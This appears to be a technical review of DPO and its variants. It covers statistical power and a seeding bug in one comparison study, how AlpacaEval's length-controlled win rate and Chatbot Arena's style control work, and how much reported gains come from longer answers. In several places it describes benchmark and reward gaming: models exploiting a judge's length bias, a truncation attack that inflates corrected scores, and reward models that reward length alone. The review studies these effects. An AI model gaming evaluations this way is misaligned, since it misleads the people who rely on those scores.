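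Bonferroni is a cautious correction. Alternatives in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, include Holm's procedure, which relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Applied to Li's p-values, Holm's procedure and Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% limit both give the same answer as Bonferroni. With a 10% limit, Benjamini–Hochberg counts ORPO and DPOP as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse. The conclusion that no variant wins thus depends partly on how strictly one limits false alarms.

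### Could five seeds detect a small gain?

Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 1 point or more. The reported deviations don't support this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the true difference, $z_{\alpha/2}$ depends on the significance threshold, and $z_\beta$ depends on the desired power. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient in the loss.) For a threshold of 0.0026 and 80% power, the z-values are 3.01 and 0.84. With five seeds and DPO's standard deviation of σ = 2.27, solving for Δ gives 5.5 points.

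Even that is too optimistic, because the formula assumes σ is known exactly, and five runs give only a rough estimate. A t-test accounts for this. With five runs of each method, the difference must be 4.3 standard errors to pass the corrected threshold. One standard error is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points, so the measured difference must be at least about 6.2 points. For an 80% chance of measuring a difference that large, the true difference must be about 7.7 points. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the true difference needed for an 80% chance of passing would still be 4.6 points.

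The next table shows roughly how many seeds per method Li would have needed for smaller gains, with the same deviation, threshold and power.

| True gain (points) | 7.7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds per method | 5 | 12 | 41 | 155 |

After the correction, the interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about −2 to +10 points. ORPO's scores hardly varied between runs, so DPO's runs account for more than 90% of the variance behind that interval. All 19 comparisons use the same five DPO runs, so more DPO runs would have made every comparison more precise. Fifteen more would have cut the standard error of ORPO's lead from 1.05 points to about 0.57, if DPO's standard deviation had stayed the same.

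### A bug in the seeds

The deviations are doubtful. After the main experiments, Li found that the software had not passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training data. Every run therefore used the data in the same order, and for methods that don't generate new answers during training, nothing else was random. DPO, one of these methods, scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds at this model size.

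It is hard to see, then, why DPO has a deviation of 2.27 points in the 20-method experiment, or why all 20 methods have deviations above zero. Li reports that 12 of the 20 ended with byte-identical losses across all five seeds. Identical models that always pick their most probable next token should get the same scores. Small numerical differences during evaluation might have caused the variation, but then the deviations wouldn't measure the randomness of training, and the p-values would be hard to interpret.

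Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods three times each. These scores, in percent, are better evidence.

| Method | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 53.90 | 55.19 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 52.01 | 52.54 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 48.90 | 53.22 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 48.22 | 49.58 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 36.85 | 41.09 |

IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by more than 2 points. The kind of t-test that Li used gives a p-value of about 0.01 for IPO's 3.2-point lead, which is low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for the three variants retrained here. So at least one variant may beat DPO in Li's setup.

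That test covers only the randomness of training, because every run was tested on the same 1,319 problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, the choice of problems adds an error of about 1.4 points to the difference between two models. With both sources of error included, IPO's lead is about 2.2 standard errors, which still passes the ordinary 95% threshold but no longer passes the corrected one.

DPO's deviation in the reruns was 0.61 points, and SimPO's and KTO's were about 1.8. With five seeds, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power at the corrected threshold requires a deviation below 0.3 points. Only IPO's deviation, at 0.22 points, was that low.

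### SimPO's settings and its first place at 7B

Li didn't tune the methods individually, arguing that default settings reflect how people use them in practice. But Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1, whereas its inventors had used 2 to 10 and Gorbatovski and colleagues found 1 to 2 best in their chat experiments. Li's γ of 0.5 was also five times β, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO result on Mistral with γ at half of β.

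The ratio matters because the value inside SimPO's σ is β times the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected answers, minus γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it is zero when the gap is 0.5. With Li's settings, the gap would have to be 5, which means making the chosen answer's tokens about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's on average. Very few pairs of sensible answers differ that much, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already orders correctly. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is therefore strong evidence that these settings are poor, but only weak evidence against the method.

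The other methods, including DPO, might also have done better with tuning. Li considers this unlikely to change the conclusion and points out that ORPO's lead was large compared with the variation between runs, yet still not significant. A large effect that is not significant more likely reflects too few runs.

SimPO's ranking reversed in a larger model. Li trained the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it follows the required format. Li also reports flexible scoring, which accepts other formats.

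| Method, 7B | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO ranks first under strict scoring and fourth under flexible scoring. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the reversal, so the 7B result is poor evidence that SimPO improves mathematical reasoning in larger models. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict scoring is 2 points, or 26 problems, which is less than the 2.7 points needed to stand out from noise without pairing and close to the threshold with it. The seeding bug affected these runs too, so each method effectively had one run. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li trained 3B models with and without it and got similar results, but did not train 7B models without it.

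All the training data came from GSM8K. When Li tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder problems, the five methods compared there scored within 0.54 points of one another, less than the standard error of a single score. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models' averages were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Li concludes from this that the choice of method hardly matters outside the task used for training. At least on the general tests, though, training barely changed the averages, so they could not differ much between methods. None of these tests measures the quality of chat answers, where most of the variants' claimed gains lie.

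### When a null result is informative

A p-value above the threshold means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a useful one. If a variant were truly 3 points better than DPO, Li's experiment would have had less than a 10% chance of finding it significantly better. Li estimates that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point, but the experiment was far too small to measure an effect that precisely.

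Showing that two methods are practically equal requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests, with bounds fixed before the results were known. In Li's experiment, the hinge variant of DPO, whose loss reaches zero once the gap is large enough, scored 0.11 points above DPO. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which here runs from −2.7 to +2.9 points, so even with nearly equal scores, the experiment shows equivalence only to within about 3 points.

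The near-tie between SimPO and DPO on Mistral is more informative, because it can be compared with a specific claim. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' scores, SimPO's LC lead is at most 0.6 points. With a prompt error of 0.85 points per score and no pairing, the upper end of the 90% interval is about 2.6 points. If scores also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be about 5.7. Both intervals exclude the 6.4-point lead that Meng and colleagues reported, but neither excludes a lead of 1 or 2 points.

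## How does a length-controlled win rate work?

Most of the chat scores compared so far are length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2. They depend on a statistical correction as well as on the judge's decisions.

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that judges favor long answers. When one answer was clearly longer, the judge in the first version chose it 68% of the time, according to the documentation for *AlpacaEval* on PyPI, the Python software index. The developers initially left this uncorrected because their human raters chose the longer answer almost as often, 64% of the time. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and models could climb it by writing more. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because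 better models may also write fuller answers, so a correction has to separate the judge's preference for length from real differences in quality.

### The causal question

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, so two DPO variants in the same table are both adjusted to the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers, not to each other's.

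Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Changing the model affects the judge's choice directly, through the content of the answers, and indirectly, through their length. The LC win rate is meant to keep the direct effect and remove the indirect one. Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect of length from answers the model has already written, because asking it to write answers of the right length would also change their content.

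### Three terms in a logistic regression

AlpacaEval 2's judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, so the raw win rate is the average of 805 probabilities. Dubois and colleagues predict each one with a logistic regression:

$$q(y=1)=\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

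Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers that the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ give to prompt $x$, and $y=1$ means that the judge prefers $z_m$. The function σ is the same as in DPO's loss, but $\gamma_x$ is unrelated to SimPO's margin.

The model term is the same for every prompt and represents the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline. The length term takes the difference in length on one prompt, divides it by the standard deviation of such differences, and uses tanh to compress the result to between −1 and 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on the tested model.

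The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually hard or easy to beat. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo may be much better at coding than at other tasks. $\gamma_x$ describes the prompt, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ describes how closely the tested model's results follow the pattern of hard and easy prompts. The term mainly improves precision, because it explains variation that would otherwise add noise to the estimates of the other two terms.

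The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's varies from prompt to prompt. If a model does better on the prompts where its answers are relatively long, even after allowing for difficulty, the fitted $\phi_{m,b}$ will be positive. If its answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the two effects.

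### Fitting the terms

The prompts' difficulties have to be estimated from many models, so the fitting takes two stages. Dubois and colleagues first ran one regression on all the models on the leaderboard, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1, and kept only the 805 prompt difficulties, $\gamma_x$. They then fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model. The baseline never changes, so its $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ can be absorbed into the tested model's coefficients, which leaves three numbers to estimate from 805 judgments.

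With 128 models, there are 1,189 numbers to estimate (three per model and one per prompt) from about 103,000 judgments. To guard against overfitting, Dubois and colleagues also penalized large coefficients and used cross-validation, which fits on part of the data and tests on the rest. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. A joint refit would estimate the difficulties slightly better, but published scores would change each time a model was added.

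### Setting the length term to zero

Once the coefficients are known, the correction is simple. If both answers had the same length, the length term would be zero. Dubois and colleagues drop it, predict the judge's probability for every prompt and average the predictions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In an invented example, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the prompt's instruction term is zero. The tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than that of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.21, and σ(0.21) gives a predicted win rate of 55%, slightly ahead of the baseline. Correcting for length sets the length term to zero, which leaves a sum of −0.4 and a predicted win rate of 40%, clearly behind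 the baseline.

The next table shows the same model's predicted win rate at other lengths.

| Difference in length (standard deviations) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted win rate (%) | 27 | 40 | 49 | 55 | 59 | 60 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first standard deviation of extra length. The length term cannot exceed 0.8 however long the answers become, so the prediction never rises above 60%.

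Averaging is the last step, and doing it earlier would change the result. If the instruction term were +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the equal-length predictions would be 65% and 20%, and the LC win rate would be 42%. Averaging the instruction terms first would give 40%.

By design, the formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns a 40% win rate into 60%. Many other corrections, such as dividing a score by length, lose these properties.

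The fitted coefficients can also be used to predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, since each has a known strength relative to the same baseline. In the Mistral Instruct setup of Meng and colleagues, SimPO had an LC win rate of 32.1% against GPT-4 Turbo, and DPO had 26.8%. Ignoring the instruction terms, these correspond to model terms of −0.75 and −1.00. The difference of about 0.26 implies a modest preference for SimPO, which would win 56% of direct comparisons with DPO at equal length.

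### Agreement with human voters

Dubois and colleagues checked the correction against Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. (The PyPI documentation gives the starting value as 0.93 in some places.)

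With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about 3.8 places. At 0.98, the typical difference is about 2.2 places. The improvement is considerable, but its p-value of 0.07 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The leaderboard also covers a wide range of ability, with scores from about 2% to 50%. Ranking such different models correctly is much easier than ranking two versions of the same model that differ only in the loss function used to train them.

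The correction changed some models' scores substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's on average, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models generally rose while many open models trained on preferences fell, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias. But short answers don't guarantee a higher score, since the open model Guanaco 13B wrote answers 13% shorter than the baseline's and still lost half a point.

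### Asking a model to be brief or verbose

A more direct test is to change a model's verbosity and see whether its score changes. Dubois and colleagues told six models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to answer "with as much detail as possible". The table shows their win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Brief, raw | Brief, LC | Standard, raw | Standard, LC | Verbose, raw | Verbose, LC |
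|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score varied by 41.4 points across the three prompting styles, and its LC score varied by 9.7. The correction removed almost all of the variation in Mixtral's score. Across the six models, the standard deviation over the three styles fell from about a quarter of the average score to a tenth.

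That relative measure makes the correction look more complete than it is. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The relative variation still fell for both models because their length-controlled scores are higher overall.

Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can include something useful that a terse one omits. But simply asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its LC score by 5 points, which is comparable to many of the gains claimed for DPO's successors. A lead of that size in LC win rate is therefore not enough to rule out a difference in verbosity as the cause.

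### Protection against truncated answers

The correction makes it possible to cheat. Suppose someone keeps a model's answers on the 10% of prompts where they are about as long as the baseline's and win half the time. They cut the answers on the other 90% to a few characters, and those win 2% of the time. The raw win rate is 6.8%.

On the truncated answers, tanh is close to −1. A regression with a model term of 0 and a length coefficient of 3.9 would fit the data perfectly, because σ(0) is 50% and σ(−3.9) is 2%. The length term would account for every failure, so setting it to zero would give an LC win rate of 50%, which would rate the model as equal to GPT-4 Turbo.

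Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on the size of the length coefficient, $\phi_{m,b}$. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. When they applied a truncation attack to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, and the LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty hardly changed the scores of models whose answers had not been manipulated, but it only partly stopped the attack, and later attacks were far more successful.

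### Simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler proposals from AlpacaEval's users. One, the length-balanced win rate, is the average of the tested model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. For example, a model might win 40% of the time on 700 prompts where its answer is longer and 20% of the time on the other 105. Its raw win rate would be 37.4%, and its length-balanced win rate would be 30%.

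The 105 prompts now count as much as the other 700 combined, so a few judgments among them can change the result considerably. Someone gaming the benchmark can also fill the smaller group with hand-picked answers. The method balances only how often answers are longer and does not account for how much longer they are.

A length-normalized win rate instead divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and a logistic curve worked best. The table compares the methods, and its last column shows how many points the truncation attack added to the raw win rate of 3.7%.

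| Method | Variation with verbosity | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The length-normalized score does surprisingly well for a simple formula, and it resists truncation better than the LC score. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its result still behaves like a win rate. The regression also estimates a defined causal quantity, whereas the length-normalized score's divisor is largely arbitrary.

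### Style control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Judges and human voters can also be swayed by formatting. Dubois and colleagues noted that the same regression could include other features, and Chatbot Arena adopted this approach in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the website added four features to the Bradley–Terry model from which it computes its rankings. They are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

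$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(a_A-a_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}c_k\,s_k\Big)$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the models' strengths, $s_k$ is the difference in one style feature and $c_k$ is its effect on voters. The ranking uses only the strengths.

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. AlpacaEval would treat both gaps of 20 tokens as equal. LMSYS also uses one length coefficient for all models in Chatbot Arena, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. AlpacaEval can therefore account for a judge that rewards extra text from one model but not from another, though each of its estimates is based on far less data.

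Length affected Chatbot Arena's voters far more than formatting did. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. If LMSYS scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, a length advantage of one standard deviation would turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. Human voters also preferred longer answers, so the uncorrected Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues used for validation had some of the bias they wanted to remove.

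Formatting still mattered for individual models. The table shows how some ranks changed under each correction.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from length control and eight from formatting control. An LC win rate does not adjust for formatting, so a DPO variant could still raise its win rate by teaching a model to use more bullet points. LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length.

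LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the idea to emoji and emotional tone. Arena-Hard's original scores have no such correction, but it also has a style-controlled leaderboard, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval made LC win rates its default in March 2024, and papers on DPO variants soon adopted them as a headline result. Klu, a software company, reports on its reference page *What is AlpacaEval?* that the official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024, and calls the benchmark "stale" as of October 2026. The leaderboard's highest LC win rate, 86.46%, belongs to an entry built to expose the benchmark's weaknesses. The software has still received small updates, including an option in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge.

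Researchers have kept using it. OpenTrain AI, an index, lists papers from as late as March 2026 under the benchmark. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a collection of published scores, includes January 2026 results for the GANPO method, with LC win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct of 48.31% with SimPO and 32.34% with DPO. That DPO score is 8 points below the one Meng and colleagues reported in 2024 for the same starting model. The training data may differ, but weak DPO baselines may also still be a problem.

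New scores are difficult to compare with old ones because the standard judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records its shutdown on March 26, 2026. The same list also gives October 23 as a shutdown date, but a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, reports that the model was already unavailable. GPT-4.1 would be only a temporary replacement because OpenAI plans to shut it down on January 14, 2027.

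Changing the judge can change scores substantially. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral Large as the judge, Mistral Large's own LC win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 19.3% to 28.9%. All three judges they tried ranked five models in the same order, but those models' scores were much further apart than those of most DPO variants.

A researcher can still run a valid comparison by having one available judge score every method's answers. AlpacaEval publishes the answers of the models on its leaderboard, so the new judge could score those too, giving new estimates of each prompt's difficulty. The resulting LC win rates would be comparable with one another, but not with those in earlier papers.

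## How much of the reported gains came from longer answers?

The drop in a method's lead over DPO after length control gives a rough estimate of how much of the lead depends on length. If a variant leads by 8 points on raw win rate and by 6 on length-controlled win rate, then by this estimate length accounts for about a quarter of the lead. That share can be large only if the two methods' answers differ in length, and preference training often changes length considerably.

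### Why preference training lengthens answers

One cause is that chosen answers in the training data tend to be longer than rejected ones, so a model that learns to prefer them also learns to write more. Meng and colleagues describe a strong length bias in the pairs they used for Mistral Base, whereas the chosen and rejected answers for Mistral Instruct had similar lengths. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's answers were 62% longer than the SFT model's in the Base setup and only 8% longer in the Instruct setup. With Llama 3, DPO lengthened the Base model's answers by 46% and shortened the Instruct model's by 2%. The Instruct models already wrote much longer answers before DPO, so their answers may have had less room to grow.

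DPO's loss is another cause of longer answers. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and β times that sum acts as an implicit reward. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. A 100-token answer then has a log-ratio of 5, and a 300-token answer has one of 15. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.5 and 1.5, although the change per token is the same. Meng and colleagues point out that longer answers also produce larger gradient updates, so they can dominate training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss gave better results with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

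Even a small length bias in the preference data can lead DPO to produce much longer answers. Park and colleagues trained DPO models whose answers were about twice as long as those in the data, although the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones by only 0.05 standard deviations in dialogue and 0.2 in summarization.

To find out why, Park and colleagues measured how closely DPO's implicit reward followed answer length. They found little or no correlation among the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward among answers the trained models had written. They conclude that DPO's preference for length appears mainly on text unlike its training data, much as a reward model can give unreliable scores to unfamiliar text.

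Some of that correlation is built into the mathematics. When the trained model writes the answers, the expected log-ratio is a sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, one for each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}_t\right]\ge 0$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how much the model's prediction of token $t$ differs from the reference model's. It is never negative, so each additional token tends to add to the total. Longer answers would usually have higher implicit rewards even if the model had learned no preference for length, so the 30% to 46% figure probably overstates that preference.

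### What happened when Park and colleagues penalized length

R-DPO comes from the same derivation as DPO, with one change. Park and colleagues subtracted α|y|, a penalty proportional to length, from the reward in the RLHF problem. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

The reward still represents what raters prefer, but the last term attributes part of that preference to length, so the model doesn't need to fit that part. With α = 0.01, if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, z, the value inside σ, starts training at 1 instead of 0. This lowers σ(−z), which scales the gradient, from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, σ(−z) rises to 0.73.

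Park and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the dataset's chosen answers. Their headline gains at equal length, close to 20% in dialogue and close to 15% in summarization, come from comparing models trained with a length penalty and a small β with plain DPO models at β = 0.5. The plain DPO models had also moved less from the reference model, so the gains can't be attributed to the length penalty alone.

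At the same β, the length penalty shortened the answers considerably without significantly changing the win rate. Either DPO had won few comparisons because of its extra text, or the regularized models made up for their shorter answers with better content.

The order in which DPO learns features may also matter. In one dialogue run, its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked then, while length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the two epochs. A regularized run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward length and then fails to learn subtler features. However, DPO trains on preference data, not the judge's decisions, so it could exploit that bias only to the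 extent that those data share it.

### How much PPO gained at equal length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already found the problem in reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD).

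One study grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the reward gain at roughly equal length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

| Dataset | Length before PPO (tokens) | Length after PPO | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
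|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share at equal length was 15.1%. Stack's share is probably larger because its answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO could not gain much by extending them.

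The reward models had learned to score longer answers higher. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that chosen answers were not longer overall than rejected ones, the correlation fell to −0.13, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the original model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing the data lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

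Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows percentage win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators. The method in the last row picks the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, without further training.

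| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as a trained reward model. On WebGPT, the longest SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost to ordinary ones, while the model trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won, so the judge wasn't choosing answers by length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents repetitive padding, so a model has to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

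They also found that much of the added length was useless on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO's. But on RLCD, the same change cut answers from 94 tokens to 82, and the shorter answers won only 41%.

### DPO and its variants on AlpacaEval 2

Those experiments measured PPO's gain over an SFT model. DPO's gain over an SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 depends far less on length. The next table gives results from Meng and colleagues, with win rates in percent and average lengths in characters. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averages 2,049 characters.

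| Method | Mistral Base, raw | LC | Length | Mistral Instruct, raw | LC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 8.4 | 914 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 1,676 |
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 1,477 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 1,808 |
| R-DPO | 12.8 | 17.4 | 1,335 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 1,784 |
| IPO | 9.4 | 11.8 | 1,380 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 2,024 |
| KTO | 9.1 | 13.1 | 1,144 | 23.6 | 24.5 | 1,901 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 14.7 | 1,475 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 2,022 |
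| CPO | 8.9 | 9.8 | 1,827 | 28.8 | 23.8 | 3,245 |
| SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 1,868 | 34.8 | 32.1 | 2,193 |

In Mistral Base, DPO's answers were 62% longer than the SFT model's, but its win rate was still 6.7 points higher with length control (LC), compared with 6.3 points higher without it. Across all four setups, the LC gain was between 95% and 113% of the raw gain. Percentage points understate the correction, because the same change in log-odds, the scale the regression uses, moves a 15% win rate further than a 7% one. In log-odds, the correction removed at most 14% of DPO's gain. Length therefore explains little of DPO's improvement over SFT in these experiments.

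Length control raised most of the scores in the table because most of the models wrote shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. Meng and colleagues report scores for 40 models, ten in each of their four setups. Length control lowered the scores of all five models whose answers were longer than the baseline's on average, and raised the scores of all 31 models that averaged less than 1,950 characters. The scores of the remaining four, whose answers were close to the baseline's in length, stayed the same or fell by less than a point.

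The same pattern appears on the public leaderboard of March 2024, as reported in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

| Model | Length | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's Mistral with DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual's Mistral with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Yi 34B with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9 | 28.6 |
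| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 |

Two 7-billion-parameter models beat Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models, on raw win rate, but trail it by more than 10 points after correcting for length. The correction also cuts Snorkel's lead over the KTO model from 1.7 points to 0.3. Even the raw lead is weak evidence of how the two losses compare, because Snorkel's "best of 16" score uses the best of 16 answers to each prompt.

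The ranking model PairRM may have contributed to these long answers. Snorkel AI had its base model write several answers to each prompt, scored them with PairRM, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Any bias toward length in PairRM would carry over into the training pairs. Meng and colleagues also used PairRM in their original Instruct setups, but DPO barely lengthened the answers there, so PairRM is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

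### SimPO's lead over DPO

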